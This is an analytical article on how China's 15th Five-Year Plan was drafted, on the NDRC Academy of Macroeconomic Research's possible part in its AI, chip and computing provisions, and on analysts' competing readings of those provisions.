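# The Academy of Macroeconomic Research and the AI provisions of China's 15th Five-Year Plan

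## How China writes a five-year plan, and where the Academy fits

China's 15th Five-Year Plan sets the government's economic and social priorities for 2026 to 2030, and artificial intelligence (AI) ranks high among them. The National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the ministry in charge of economic planning, drafted the text, and the National People's Congress, China's legislature, approved it on 12 March 2026. Economists at the NDRC's research institute, the Academy of Macroeconomic Research (AMR, or the Academy), write studies for the plan's drafters. Most of these studies are unpublished, so any account of what the Academy contributed to the AI passages has to start from the drafting procedure and the Academy's place in it.

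### What force a plan has

Five-year plans began in the Soviet Union. The Chinese Communist Party adopted the model in 1953 with a first plan that set detailed quantities and prioritized heavy industry. According to *Plenums and Plans in China* (Harris, 2026), the plans loosened after market reforms began in 1979, and by the 2000s broad frameworks of priorities, with some specific projects attached, mattered more than detailed growth targets. The old planning commission took the name NDRC in 2003. In 2006 the word for "plan" in the plans' title changed from *jihua* to *guihua*, which implies more guidance and less instruction.

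A plan now mostly steers the government itself. The Law on National Development Plans, which the legislature adopted in the same session as the plan, sets out most clearly how this works; Wei (2026), in *Law on National Development Plans*, compares the final text with its three earlier drafts. Under Article 27, central government money goes first to the plan's major tasks, policies and projects. Article 23 requires the government to break the plan's main indicators down into yearly targets. Ministries and local governments must make policies that fit the plan's industrial and regional directions (Article 26), and national plans for single sectors must take it as their basis (Article 24). Article 34 makes progress on the plan "an important reference" for judging whether regions and departments have done their duty. This wording is soft and covers organisations rather than named individuals,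 though the person who runs a department will presumably feel some pressure from it.

None of this guarantees results. Zheng Shanjie, the NDRC's chairman, told legislators in April 2025 that the goals of past plans had not always matched the policy tools for reaching them. Zheng's speech appears in the legislature's gazette together with Li (2026), in *关于《中华人民共和国国家发展规划法（草案）》的说明*, the official explanation of the bill. Still, a sentence about AI in the plan is useful even without a number, because a ministry can cite it when asking for money and the next sector plan has to be consistent with it.

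### Who holds the pen

The work starts with preparatory studies, which the NDRC and other bodies commission before and during the drafting. Many people write them, and the studies do not result in a single document.

The Party's Central Committee, a body of some two hundred senior members, adopts the first text that matters, a set of Recommendations (*jianyi*) that sets the plan's direction mostly without numbers. A drafting group under Xi Jinping wrote the Recommendations for the 15th plan. The group included heads of government departments and localities, according to CGTN's *Explanation of the Recommendations of the Central Committee of the Communist Party*, and the leadership asked central departments to research 35 topics for it. An NDRC official could therefore contribute to the Recommendations, though they are a Party text.

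At the next stage, the Recommendations are turned into the Outline, the full text of the plan. The State Council, China's cabinet, formally organises this work, and the NDRC itself writes the text together with other ministries. Within the NDRC, the planning department does most of the drafting. Yang Weimin, who once headed that department, took part in or organised the drafting of the Outlines for the 9th, 10th and 11th plans, according to Tsinghua University's *杨伟民简历*, a short CV.

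If the 15th plan is typical, drafters don't have much freedom once the Recommendations are out. Harris compared the two documents and found that the Outline has 18 chapters to the Recommendations' 15 and expands on some subjects, including self-reliance in science and technology, but mostly keeps to the same topics. An institute that wants a new subject in the plan therefore has to win the argument before the Recommendations come out. Afterwards, it can still try to influence details such as targets, projects and the wording of particular tasks.

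The finished draft goes to the Party leadership and the State Council, then to the legislature. The legislature's Financial and Economic Committee gives it a first review before the annual session in March, the delegations discuss it during the session, and the full congress votes. Harris notes that the congress routinely endorses Party decisions, but thinks the term "rubber stamp" is a little unfair. Changing the Outline after it is published requires a State Council proposal, the Party leadership's consent and a vote of the congress's Standing Committee, the smaller body that sits between the annual sessions.

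Sector and local plans come last in the official order, but in practice local governments start earlier. When the Recommendations appeared in the autumn of 2025, Kruger (2025), in *What's Driving China's 15th Five-Year Plan?*, expected national and local governments to start drawing up their own plans from them, with specific targets. Article 36 of the new law requires provinces to send their drafts to the national planning department, which checks how they fit with the national plan, and to file the final version there after the provincial congress has approved it. The NDRC also drafts the guidance on carrying out the national plan, so it still influences the text, and may still want research, after the vote in March.

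The US-China Business Council's *National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC)* (2020) lists industrial policy, price reform and fixed-asset investment among the other fields the ministry directs. Advice that convinces the NDRC can therefore influence an investment decision without first appearing in a plan.

### What the 2026 law requires of research and experts

Articles 7 and 15 of the law assign the drafting to "the State Council's competent department" for national development plans, working with other departments. In practice, that department is the NDRC. The law does not mention the NDRC or the Academy by name.

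Article 10 requires preparatory studies. Researchers must examine major long-range problems, assess how conditions at home and abroad are developing, and propose a basic line of thought for the plan. Under Article 11, the drafters must compare several options for the main targets, policies and projects. Article 13 requires them to consult specialists on important questions and produce a written report on the result. The specialists must give the state objective advice and must not disclose any state secrets or confidential work matters they learn of in the process.

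Article 14 requires the drafters to make full use of the "auxiliary" support of think tanks and other bodies. The April 2025 draft of the bill listed only research institutions and think tanks. The September draft added universities, and the December draft added industry associations. Every version kept the word "auxiliary". The law therefore gives an in-house institute no privilege over a university or a trade body, though the institute may have an advantage from belonging to the ministry.

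The rules on submitting and publishing documents help explain why so little of this advice reaches the public. The experts' report goes to the Party leadership and the State Council with the draft plan (Article 15). For the legislature, Article 16 specifies only an evaluation of the previous plan and "other relevant materials". The law requires the government to publish the plan, any amendments and the mid-term evaluation, but not the preparatory studies or the experts' report.

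The law took effect on publication, on 12 March 2026, the same day the legislature approved the Outline. It therefore did not govern the drafting of the 15th plan, and nobody can cite Article 10 or 13 as proof that a given study or consultation took place in 2024 or 2025. The law is better evidence of how plans were customarily made. Zheng told the legislators that the bill's first purpose was to turn settled practice into law. Zheng's ministry wrote the bill with the Ministry of Justice, after five rounds of comments from more than 70 central bodies and over 100 local governments, and the drafters were largely describing their own routine. The articles on carrying out a plan, however, have applied to the 15th plan from its first day.

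### The Academy

The Academy's Chinese name, 国家发展改革委宏观经济研究院, begins with the ministry's name and translates as "NDRC Academy of Macroeconomic Research". The same institution is also called the Chinese Academy of Macroeconomic Research (CAMR) in English. China-US Focus' *Wang Changlin* (2019) gives both names side by side.

Specialised institutes do much of the Academy's research. The most relevant to AI is the institute for industrial and technological economics (产业经济与技术经济研究所), which covers high-technology industry and innovation policy. Others deal with regional development, investment, and economic system and management. Official documents tend to call them NDRC institutes without mentioning the Academy. A study credited to "an NDRC institute" may well be the Academy's work, which makes the Academy's contributions hard to count. The link often shows only in people's careers. Wang Yiming,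 for example, headed the regional institute and rose to vice-president of the Academy, according to Tsinghua University's *简历*, an older CV. The Academy also has a department of policy study and consultation, whose director-general, Sun Xuegong, commented on the new plan in China Services Info's *Robust start on track for 15th five year plan* around the time when the plan was approved.

The president, Huang Hanquan, makes public appearances as part of the job. In *中国经济圆桌会丨专家：中国经济“稳”有基础“进”有动力*, a July 2026 round-table by the state news agency Xinhua, Huang (2026) explained why the economy was steady and forecast that AI-related industries would grow by more than 30 percent that year. Such appearances are a guide to the official line but a poor guide to the Academy's private advice to the ministry, where its researchers have more reason to mention problems.

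Besides appearing on television and writing confidential memos, the Academy's people publish in journals and books, where outsiders can read the arguments they are willing to sign. While vice-president, Wang Yiming edited the journal *宏观经济研究* ("Macroeconomic Research"), which also published work by Yang Weimin, the former head of the planning department. From 2009 to 2014, the head of the industry institute published a yearly report on China's industrial development.

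### How advice gets into a plan

Commissioned studies are the easiest channel to document. By 2014 Wang Changlin, then head of the industry and technology institute, had led more than fifty of them for the NDRC, other ministries and local governments, according to *王昌林简历*, a CV published by China's patent office, CNIPA. Some are for a particular plan. Wang Yun, a unit head at the NDRC's Institute of Economic Research, advises the ministry and the State Council, and Wang's listed projects include one on how to expand consumer demand during the 12th plan, according to the World Economic Forum's *Wang Yun*.

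Internal reports are much harder to follow because they usually go only to officials. The ministry's research prizes give a partial view. NDRC's *2017年度国家发展和改革委员会优秀研究成果获奖名单* (2018), the list of winners for 2017, records a first prize for an Academy study on the theory and policy framework of "supply-side structural reform", then a leading slogan of economic policy. Huang Hanquan was one of its ten authors. The list gives titles and names but no findings, and a prize is not evidence that anyone acted on the work. Three other teams won first prizes that year, one from the China Center for International Economic Exchanges, another think tank, so the ministry plainly reads research from outside its own Academy.

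Researchers sometimes help draft the plans themselves, and there is a documented case from earlier plans. According to the 2014 CV, Wang Changlin had a part in the national plans for high-technology industry and for the biological industry in both the 11th and 12th plan periods (2006–2010 and 2011–2015), and in the 12th-period plan for "strategic emerging industries", the government's term for young sectors it wants to promote. Wang also sat on the expert committee that advised the government on those industries. This is about the most direct involvement in drafting that the public record shows for a researcher from one of these institutes. But these were sector plans, a level below the Outline, and the CV lists drafting and research together, so it does not show which sentences, if any, Wang wrote.

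Researchers from outside the NDRC also help draft the plans. Zhang Liqun of the Development Research Center, a think tank directly under the State Council, served on the drafting committees for the 8th through 12th plans, according to Nomura's *Zhang Liqun*. When an idea from an Academy paper later appears in a plan, a rival institute may have proposed it too.

The last channel is the movement of people between the Academy and the ministry. According to Tsinghua University's *宋晓梧简介*, Song Xiaowu was at one time president of the Academy and a member of the NDRC's leading Party group, the few officials who run the ministry. Wang Yiming spent most of a career at the Academy, became deputy secretary-general of the NDRC in 2014 and moved to the Development Research Center a year later. According to the later version of Tsinghua University's *简历*, Wang repeatedly took part in preparatory studies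 for national plans and helped draft documents for the Central Economic Work Conference, the yearly meeting at which Party leaders set economic policy.

The career that matters most for the 15th plan is Wang Changlin's. After running the industry and technology institute, Wang became executive vice-president of the Academy and then its president. Wang was president in September 2020, when *'Dual-circulation does not mean seclusion'* (Ouyang, 2020) reported Wang's views on the economy. Wang then served as vice-president of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, and in March 2025 the State Council made Wang a deputy head of the NDRC (Xinhua, *China's State Council appoints, removes officials*, 2025). The ministry's leaders therefore included a former president of the Academy who specialised in high-technology industry while the ministry turned the Recommendations into the Outline.

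Trivium China's *NDRC stacks leadership with technocrats* (2025) describes the post as a "part-time" deputy directorship, an unusual arrangement, and no public document assigns Wang any passage of the plan. But the post does carry real duties. Wang led the NDRC's January 2026 press briefing on getting the new plan period started, which *推动“十五五”开好局起好步* (Wei and Wei, 2026) covered. In August, according to Xinhua's *China striving to ensure good start to 15th Five-Year Plan period* (2026), Wang presented the legislature with the government's report on the first year's progress.

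## The preparatory studies of 2024 and 2025

The NDRC's planning department was paying researchers to study the Outline two years before the legislature approved it. The department writes questions about the coming plan period, invites institutions to bid for them and gives each winning team a small contract. These commissioned studies are the easiest of the preparatory studies to trace, because the department publishes its questions. It does not routinely publish the answers, and the one question known to be directly about AI has no publicly identified winner.

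### A call for bids in March 2024

On 18 March 2024 the department put 16 research questions out to bid, its second batch of that year, in NDRC's *国家发展改革委发展战略和规划司2024年第二批研究课题征集公告* (2024). The subjects included transport networks, vocational training, care for orphans, the international use of the yuan and the risk of a financial crisis. Eleven of the questions refer to the 15th plan period by name.

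Most of them follow the same pattern. Researchers assess the present situation, identify problems, and propose a general approach with main tasks and policy measures. On transport and on the distribution of goods, the department also wanted suggestions for major projects. On land, it wanted an estimate of how much the country would need to build on during the plan period. The finished studies would look a lot like draft passages of a plan, which is presumably what the department wanted.

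None of the 16 questions is about AI. In the closest one, on supply chains, the department asked for ways to measure their security, a warning system, and a list of the industries and links on which the whole economy depends. An answer would almost certainly have covered chips, although the department did not name them.

Applicants had eleven days, until 29 March, to post two stamped copies of their proposal. The department offered about 100,000 yuan per topic, then worth some $14,000, and wanted the work finished by the end of July. Teams therefore had four months at most, including an opening session, a mid-term review and a final review. A team could write a good desk study in that time, but probably could not run a large survey or build a new economic model.

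Bidders were in principle to be public institutions or social organisations, which include associations and other non-profit bodies. Each needed a lead researcher with a doctorate or a title at associate-professor level, who could bid for only one topic. "In principle" leaves room for exceptions, but a company that builds AI models could not expect to lead one of these studies and could at best talk to the researchers who did.

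The ownership clause matters most for tracing the advice. The planning department owns the results, and a team that wants to publish them must first get the department's consent, then acknowledge the department's funding in print. A good and influential study may therefore have left no public trace beyond its title.

The department also commissions research when no new plan is due. In 2021, when the 14th plan had just begun, it sought studies to help carry it out, including one on how to allocate resources for basic research (*国家发展改革委发展战略和规划司2021年度研究课题征集公告*). Calls for research on the 15th plan continued into 2025. The NDRC's rural economy department was still inviting bids on 24 June 2025, four months before the Party adopted the Recommendations, including on a question about county-level industries in the new plan period.

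### Who won the contracts

Shortly before the Recommendations came out, the research firm China Policy counted 74 questions from the planning department and found announced winners for 65 of them. Some questions went to more than one institution, so there were 70 assignments in total.

| Recipient | Assignments | Share of 70 |
|---|---|---|
| Universities | 29 | 41% |
| NDRC units | 16 | 23% |
| – the Academy | 8 | 11% |
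| – State Information Centre | 5 | 7% |
| – other NDRC units | 3 | 4% |
| Everyone else | 25 | 36% |

The NDRC's own units won 16 of the 70 assignments, or 23 percent. China Policy puts their share at 30 percent, which is 16 as a share of the 53 assignments that went to institutions in Beijing. The difference matters a little for the Academy, because the higher figure makes the competition look more internal to the NDRC than it was. Universities together won almost twice as many assignments as the NDRC's units. Tsinghua and Zhejiang University took four topics each, and a planning institute under the Zhejiang provincial government took three.

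Still, eight assignments is a lot for one institution, twice as many as Tsinghua won and half of all those given to the NDRC's units. The State Information Centre, which came second among those units, specialises in IT and data, so it is a natural rival to the Academy on AI.

Science and technology and macroeconomic policy were the most common subjects, with 14 of the 74 questions each (19 percent). Trade had 11 and social policy ten. China Policy does not list the titles of the Academy's eight topics alongside these totals, and it is unclear whether any of them concerned AI, computing or another technology. If the Academy's topics were spread across subjects in the same proportions as the full list, one or two would fall under science and technology. The actual number could be higher, because the Academy has an institute for industry and technology, or lower, because it also does a great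 deal of macroeconomic work.

A full list of winners for the 15th plan would show who was studying AI for the ministry, though not what they concluded. The government has published such lists before. The one for the 13th plan, published in May 2014, gives the topic, institution and lead researcher for each study. It shows, for example, that a research institute of the industry ministry won the study of the "information economy" and that a management school in Shanghai won the one on strategic emerging industries. Two teams, one of them at Tsinghua, worked on the same question about innovation, so the drafters could compare their answers.

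China Policy's figures also cover only one department. In April 2024 the South China University of Technology, in Guangzhou, forwarded calls from five others to its staff in *【项目申报】转发国家发展改革委国民经济综合司等司局2024年度研究课题的申报通知* (2024). These departments handle the national economy as a whole, the private economy, the rural economy, public finance and credit, and the evaluation of policy. The social development department also ran a call, offering up to 120,000 yuan per topic. Its first question covered the guiding ideas, main targets, basic principles and major projects for social policy in the 15th plan period, which amounts to an outline of a whole chapter. Other questions were meant for separate plans on public services and on ageing.

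The Academy may have won contracts from any of these departments. Its 11 percent share covers only one department's open competition, so it is weak evidence of the Academy's share of all the ministry's research.

### The question about AI

The clearest sign that someone wanted advice on AI for the plan is the fourth item in a list of 18 research questions on SCUT's website. Its title translates as "Research on the prospects for industrialising AI in key fields, and on application scenarios, in the 15th Five-Year Plan period". Industrialising AI here means turning it from a technology into products and businesses that people pay for. Application scenarios are the settings where they would use it, such as a factory line or a hospital ward.

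The team's first task was to identify the main fields of technical breakthroughs in AI worldwide, now and in the coming years, and to assess the trends and prospects for turning AI into an industry. It was then to analyse China's own path, with its strengths and weaknesses. Finally, it was to propose which fields and scenarios China should prioritise between 2026 and 2030, by what route, and with what tasks and measures.

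The question assumes that China should speed up the commercial use of AI, and the researchers were to work out where and how. It does not ask whether some uses should wait, what could go wrong, or who should regulate the results. Nor does it ask for a numerical target, unlike the second question in the same list, which asks for a suggested GDP growth rate and for indicators of efficiency and economic structure, with values for 2030. An AI study that kept to its brief would have given the drafters priorities and projects, and perhaps no numbers.

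The planning department's March 2024 call had separate questions on the supply of strategic minerals, the security of supply chains and systemic financial risk. Neither that call nor the list of 18 has a comparable question about AI's risks, or any question about its effect on jobs. In the public questions, AI appears as a source of growth. This does not prove that AI safety went unstudied. The briefs are only one paragraph long, a team could have added a chapter on risk, and other ministries that regulate AI may have commissioned their own studies.

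Two other items on the list come close to the subject. The eighth is about which "future industries", the official term for industries based on immature technologies, have the most potential and how the state should nurture them. It names no technology, so the answer could have covered AI at length or not at all. The fifth is about what prevents education, science and the training of skilled people from supporting one another, and links this to the people China needs for self-reliance in science and technology. No item mentions computing power.

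#### Who asked, when, and who answered

SCUT's copy of the list shows no date, issuer or winner. The issuer was probably the NDRC's planning department. SCUT also keeps a copy of the March 2024 questions, which certainly came from that department, and both documents have the same heading followed by numbered titles, each with a paragraph of guidance. The heading alone is weak evidence, since the social development department used it too. But that department printed a fee and a contact person under each of its questions, and the list of 18 has neither. The range of subjects, from AI and tax reform to pensions and carbon emissions, also suits a department that has to write a plan covering everything. However, the department for the national economy as a whole also has a broad remit and had its own call open in spring 2024, so the attribution is not certain.

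The list is harder to date. It must be older than the plan, since it was meant to gather ideas for it. Its thirteenth question mentions a capital market that coordinates investment and financing, in almost the same words as the Party's reform decision of July 2024, which suggests that the list was written after that decision. If so, the question on AI went out too late for the round of studies due in July 2024, and the department would have received the answer closer to the drafting of the Recommendations.

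No winner has been publicly identified. If the question was one of the 65 with announced teams, the Academy's eight assignments would give it about a one-in-eight chance of holding it. Its expertise in high-technology industry should improve those odds, but the State Information Centre and the engineering universities were strong competitors for this topic. The Academy can reasonably be considered a leading candidate, but this evidence does not establish that it did the plan's AI study.

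### What the calls do not capture

The Academy's share of the preparatory work was probably larger than the count of bids suggests. According to China Policy, the NDRC commissions certain core topics directly from linked institutes and in-house researchers, without competition. The 2014 list is consistent with this. None of its first 18 entries went to the Academy, but the ministry's own institute is unlikely to have had no part in preparing a five-year plan. The NDRC more likely used the open calls to reach people outside its own network. If AI counted as a core topic for the 15th plan, the most important study of it may never have gone out to bid.

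The calls do not cover the internal reports that Academy researchers write for officials. These reports have no call or list of winners, and usually no public title. The calls also do not cover the 35 topics that the Party leadership had central departments research for the Recommendations.

Articles that Academy researchers published under their own names before October 2025 would be better evidence of their views on AI, computing power, future industries and jobs, and readers could check the arguments against the plan. The contract terms require anyone who publishes results from one of the planning department's studies to print the acknowledgement, so an article on AI that carries it would be a public version of advice that the plan's drafters had paid for. An article without it would still show what its author was willing to argue in public, but readers couldn't tell whether anyone at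 the ministry had asked for the work.

Even a complete set of winners and reports would not show whose advice the drafters took, partly because some of the ideas were already in the research questions. Under the sixth of the 18 items, researchers were to base their work on closely combining "investing in things" with "investing in people". If a study repeats that formula and the plan then uses it, the phrase still came from the ministry. Similarly, faster industrialisation of AI was already in the AI question, so its appearance in the plan would not show that the winning team had influenced the drafters. The team could have influenced only the narrower choices, such as which industries come first and which scenarios deserve public money.

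Scholars outside the Academy were giving similar advice at the time, so drafters who wanted support for an ambitious passage on AI had plenty of it. China Policy describes the views of Yan Yilong, a planning specialist at Tsinghua who has led research and evaluation work for the NDRC on two earlier plans. Yan argued that AI was already reshaping whole sectors and beating older industries on quality and reliability, and warned planners not to neglect consumer demand. Cui Youping, a professor at a Party research institute, expected spending on research and development to keep rising from about 3 percent of GDP, led by advanced chips, AI and new energy.

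Some of the research had a purpose other than proposing policy. For 2025, the 习近平经济思想研究中心, a research centre devoted to Xi Jinping's economic thought, wanted a study of how the Party has led the economy through its 14 previous five-year plans. Under the brief, the work was to support both the Recommendations and the Outline. Such a study helps officials explain and justify a plan, but the plan's text is unlikely to contain a policy that came from it.

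The studies could also feed into documents below the Outline. China Policy catalogued about 150 plans that followed the 14th Five-Year Plan by 2022 and some 250 by 2023, and expected a similar number for the 15th. A detailed proposal for AI in logistics or elderly care might be too specific for the Outline but suit one of these plans. If an AI study's results are missing from the Outline, that does not necessarily mean the ministry ignored them.

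## From the Recommendations to the Outline: AI, computing and self-reliance

In January 2025, while the NDRC was still commissioning studies, the Politburo, the Party's inner leadership, decided that the Central Committee would consider the Party's Recommendations later that year. It set up a drafting group under Xi Jinping, with Premier Li Qiang and three other top leaders as his deputies. By October the group had a text that settled the broad direction on AI but gave little detail and no numbers.

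### How the Party drafted the Recommendations

Xi described the drafting process to the Central Committee in a speech that Xinhua published in English. The drafting group first met on 11 February. Later that month, six teams went to study conditions in 12 provinces and regions, and central departments received 35 research topics. Xi met provincial leaders in Shanghai on 30 April, and Li Qiang then held three more meetings, one with scientists and technologists. The public left more than three million comments online, which officials condensed into about 1,500 suggestions.

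On 4 August the group sent a draft to selected Party members, including retired senior officials. It then made 218 changes in response to 452 comments, and the Central Committee adopted the revised draft at its meeting of 20–23 October.

This timetable left advisers little time, since the group had a draft ready to circulate less than six months after its first meeting. Xi does not break the later changes down by subject, so outsiders cannot tell whether any of them concerned AI.

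Xi also does not list the 35 topics or the departments that studied them. He mentions neither the NDRC nor the Academy, and the Chinese original is no more specific. He does not mention AI either. He picks out seven issues for comment, and the closest he comes to AI in discussing them is a passing reference to "Digital China". In the same passage, he warns local officials against "rushing headlong into new initiatives" in advanced technology.

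Xi's most useful remark for the NDRC was that the objectives in the Recommendations were mainly qualitative, and that the drafters of the Outline should work out the necessary figures and some of the specific arrangements. Choosing indicators and setting their values is economists' work, so if the Academy had a say in the AI provisions after October 2025, it probably had the most room to influence these figures. The speech is not evidence that it had a say.

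### What the Recommendations contain

Most of the Recommendations' content on AI is in item 14, a single paragraph on digital China. The Party wants breakthroughs in AI theory and core technology, and an efficient supply of computing power, algorithms and data. It also wants officials to fully carry out AI+, the programme the State Council set out in August 2025 to spread AI through industry, public services and administration. It wants AI to change how scientists do research, and China to seize the "commanding heights" of AI's industrial use. The paragraph also covers a national data market and, briefly, AI governance.

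In item 11, on self-reliance, the Party authorises "extraordinary measures" to achieve decisive breakthroughs in integrated circuits, basic software and four other fields, along the whole chain of production. Item 10 lists a national computing network among the infrastructure China should build somewhat ahead of demand. Item 8 lists embodied AI (AI that controls robots and other machines) as one of several future sources of growth, alongside quantum technology, fusion power and 6G.

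### What the Outline adds

In the Recommendations, digital China is the last item in the section on science and technology. The Outline gives it a separate part, Part Four, with one chapter on computing, algorithms and data, one on the uses of AI, and one on rules. Part Three covers self-reliance. The Outline also adds boxes listing tasks and projects, which contain much of the new technical detail. EUCLERA's English translation, *Outline of the 15th Five-Year Plan (2026-2030)*, includes the boxes and comes from a technical-assistance project on Chinese legal reform.

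On chips, the Outline repeats the Party's sentence about decisive breakthroughs almost word for word and adds ways of organising the work. In one, the state publishes a problem and teams compete to take it on. In another, several teams race to solve the same problem. The government will also try paying by results. The box on frontier science lists high-performance AI chips and the basic software to run them, as well as research on interpretability, or working out why a model behaves as it does.

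A second box, on manufacturing, calls for chipmakers to refine their mature processes, improve their advanced ones, and develop the equipment and materials for both. It also calls for progress in combining memory with processing, stacking circuits in three dimensions, and merging electronics with optics. These techniques could improve performance without the finest production processes, which US export controls have made hard for China to reach. The boxes set no targets for chips' process generation, production volume or domestic market share.

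The passage on computing is mostly about making better use of data centres. Planners want clusters at national hubs, with modest expansion elsewhere for uses that need a fast response. They also want a platform that monitors computing power across the country and directs work to where there is capacity. Data centres would be planned together with green electricity, and costs would be lowered for small firms. Public bodies may buy computing as a service or lease it. For "ultra-large-scale" AI clusters, they propose only feasibility studies.

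The Outline sets no target for computing capacity, although the same infrastructure box calls for 500,000 base stations for 5G-Advanced, the next step in mobile networks. One plausible reason is that nobody knew in March 2026 how many advanced chips China could make or buy by 2030.

The Outline is much more specific about AI models than the Recommendations are. Chapter 12 covers better model architectures and more efficient ways to train and run models. Developers of models, chips, cloud services and applications are supposed to work together under the slogan "model–chip–cloud–application". The Outline encourages multimodal AI, which handles images and sound as well as text, along with agents, embodied AI and swarm intelligence. It also calls for general-purpose and industry-specific large models to develop side by side, with valuable uses driving improvements, and for a system to evaluate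 what models can do. A single clause covers "exploring" pathways to general AI.

The government is also to build collections of text and other material for training AI, create high-quality datasets for six sectors including energy, health and finance, and set rules on the reasonable use of training data. Open source, the practice of publishing software or models for others to use and modify, does not appear in the AI paragraph of the Recommendations. The Outline has one sentence on building up the open-source system, in Chapter 13, and a mention of open source under global cooperation in the box on AI+.

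### Where the numbers stand

Three figures often come up in connection with the plan and AI, and only the first is a target in the Outline.

| Figure | Where it stands | Force |
|---|---|---|
| Core digital industries at 12.5% of GDP in 2030, up from 10.5% in 2024 | The Outline's table of main indicators | "Anticipatory" |
| 90% adoption of AI devices, agents and applications by 2030 | The AI+ document | Aspirational |
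| 10 trillion yuan for AI-related industries | Outside the Outline | At most an official forecast |

Every indicator in the Outline's innovation category is "anticipatory". Under Chapter 62, the government is supposed to create favourable conditions for anticipatory indicators and for industrial development in general. By contrast, it assigns responsibility for meeting binding indicators, such as the cut in carbon emissions per unit of GDP.

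To reach 12.5 percent in six years, the core digital industries would have to grow about 3 percent a year faster than the economy as a whole. But the figure is a poor measure of AI because these industries also include telecommunications and cloud computing. A few strong years for mobile networks could bring the target closer with no change in AI.

The 90 percent goal is easy to misread. Arcesati, in *China’s next five-year bet on AI*, a commentary for the Berlin think tank MERICS, describes it as the penetration of AI devices, agents and applications, with 70 percent due by 2027 and ubiquitous use by 2035. *China’s five-year plan emphasises ‘orderly’ AI development amid global tech volatility*, a South China Morning Post report carried by The Star, makes the much bigger claim that AI is to be integrated into "90 per cent of China's economy". A firm whose staff use one AI assistant might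 count as an adopter while working much as before. Arcesati treats the percentages as signals to officials and companies about where to direct their efforts. The percentages do not appear in the Outline's main text or its table of indicators.

The 10 trillion yuan figure appears in neither the main text nor the boxes on chips, computing and AI, so it is not a target of the plan. The planning law's requirement to break the main indicators down into yearly targets does not apply to it.

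### The change since the 14th plan

The 14th Five-Year Plan, adopted in 2021, treated AI mainly as one of several fields of frontier research that the state wanted to advance. In DigiChina's specialist forum *Technology in China's 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026), Paul Triolo of the Asia Society Policy Institute explains that the 14th plan came before the main US controls on chip exports and before generative AI became the centre of technological competition. It covered chips and AI as part of a familiar programme of industrial upgrading. In the new plan, Triolo argues, AI has become "the organizing logic" of a broad industrial transformation, and planners focus far more on controlling critical technologies.

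The break is less sharp in some areas. The *China Bulletin* (2026), written by staff of the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises the US Congress, traces the interest in adoption and open source to earlier documents, including the 14th plan and a 2017 national AI plan. It describes the new text as more specific and more technical, and notes that the technologies named follow recent industry developments, such as Alibaba's multimodal models and the popularity of the agent start-up Manus. The drafters may therefore have been responding to companies as much as directing them in this area.

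Analysts often illustrate the change by counting mentions of AI, but their counts differ. Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute for International Economics, also in the DigiChina forum, counts 52 in the new plan and six in the old one. The Star also counts 52 in the new plan, but 11 in the old one. In another analysis, the count for the new plan is only 30.

The boxes probably explain the gap. The Chinese term for AI, 人工智能, occurs 30 times in the Outline's main text, excluding the boxes, and the box on AI+ alone would add many more. Boxes may also explain why there are two figures for 2021. If the count was six without boxes and 11 with them, then mentions rose about fivefold either way, from six to 30 or from 11 to 52. Chorzempa's almost ninefold increase would then come from comparing a 2021 count without boxes to a new count with them.

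### Tracing one idea: application scenarios

The term "application scenarios" is a good test of how far wording can be traced back to an adviser, because the idea appears at every stage. The research question on industrialising AI was which fields and scenarios China should put first. If the answer shaped the plan, the Outline might contain choices that the drafters could not have found elsewhere.

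The next stage is the State Council's AI+ document of August 2025, which describes China's advantages as plentiful data, a complete industrial system and a wide range of application scenarios. The opening of Part Four of the Outline lists the same three advantages in the same order and in almost the same words.

The AI paragraph of the Recommendations has no such list and does not mention scenarios. They come up elsewhere, in passages on future industries and on turning research into products. The Outline therefore probably took this phrase from AI+ or from a source that both texts share.

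Other wording in the Outline did come through the Party's Recommendations. Their sentence about seizing the commanding heights and combining AI with industry, culture, public services and social governance reappears in Chapter 13. The drafters added scientific and technological innovation to the list.

The choice of scenarios is in the box on AI+. In EUCLERA's translation, AI is to balance power grids, forecast the output of wind and solar plants, help farmers with breeding and disease control, tutor pupils, and assist with diagnosis in local clinics. Robots are to work where labour is short or conditions are dangerous. This is the kind of answer the research question required, but the box follows the six headings of the AI+ document (science, industry, consumption, well-being, governance and global cooperation), so a drafter could have written it from that document without a separate study.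 The Star also reports that the draft drew on the language of AI+, and the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission staff describe the plan as deepening the programme's vision.

The wording therefore points to the AI+ document and is not independent evidence of the Academy's involvement. The Academy's researchers may still have advised on that document, in which case their ideas would have reached the Outline in exactly these words. The dates do not settle the question either, because the AI+ document came out in the same month that the Party circulated its draft. The two groups of drafters were probably working at the same time and could have borrowed from each other. The word "scenarios" is too common to identify a source, since the Outline also applies it to low-altitude aviation and shopping.

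### An all-in bet or a cautious text?

Analysts disagree about how much China is staking on AI. Shortly before the legislature adopted the Outline, Arcesati expected an "all-in embrace" of AI across policy on industry, science, energy, data and education. Arcesati thinks Party leaders believe technology can solve almost anything, from population ageing to climate change, but doubts that cash-strapped local governments and AI companies with little or no profit can deliver this.

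In *Why Beijing Is Playing It Safe With AI*, a commentary in the business magazine Caixin, Chen (2026) calls the tone of the finished plan "remarkably subdued". Chen contrasts this with the industry's success, noting that Chinese developers had seven of the 28 top models on one index on 10 March. According to Caixin's summary of the piece, the caution comes from fear of disruption in the labour market, and state money favours industrial automation over cutting-edge research. The claim about state money can't be checked against the Outline, which contains no budget for AI.

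Much of this disagreement comes from focusing on different aspects of AI policy. Arcesati's expectation about the spread of AI through the economy holds up well, since the box on AI+ covers uses from energy exploration to home design. Chen's description better fits the passages on the most advanced AI, where general AI gets one clause and the largest computing clusters get only a feasibility study.

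Readers disagree even about that clause. Johanna Costigan, a writer in the DigiChina forum, translates the term as "general-purpose" AI and thinks it refers less to the human-like intelligence that American laboratories talk about. Costigan also notes that the government's 2026 work report omits the subject, which suggests a long-term goal. Triolo reads the same words as artificial general intelligence. The staff of the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission go further and see a strong emphasis on basic research and a deliberate hedge across several routes to general AI. Costigan's more modest reading fits the text better, because the Chinese sentence encourages four technologies and then adds the exploration of general AI, without describing the four as routes to it.

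Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China argues in the DigiChina forum that export controls have pushed computing planners towards efficiency. The national network would send work to underused data centres, and central coordination would stop local governments from building unneeded ones. Public cloud services would pool chips now scattered across small installations. Schaefer cites figures from a state-backed think tank that put cloud use at about 28 percent in China and 60 percent in the United States. The lack of a capacity target and the caution about giant clusters support Schaefer's reading.

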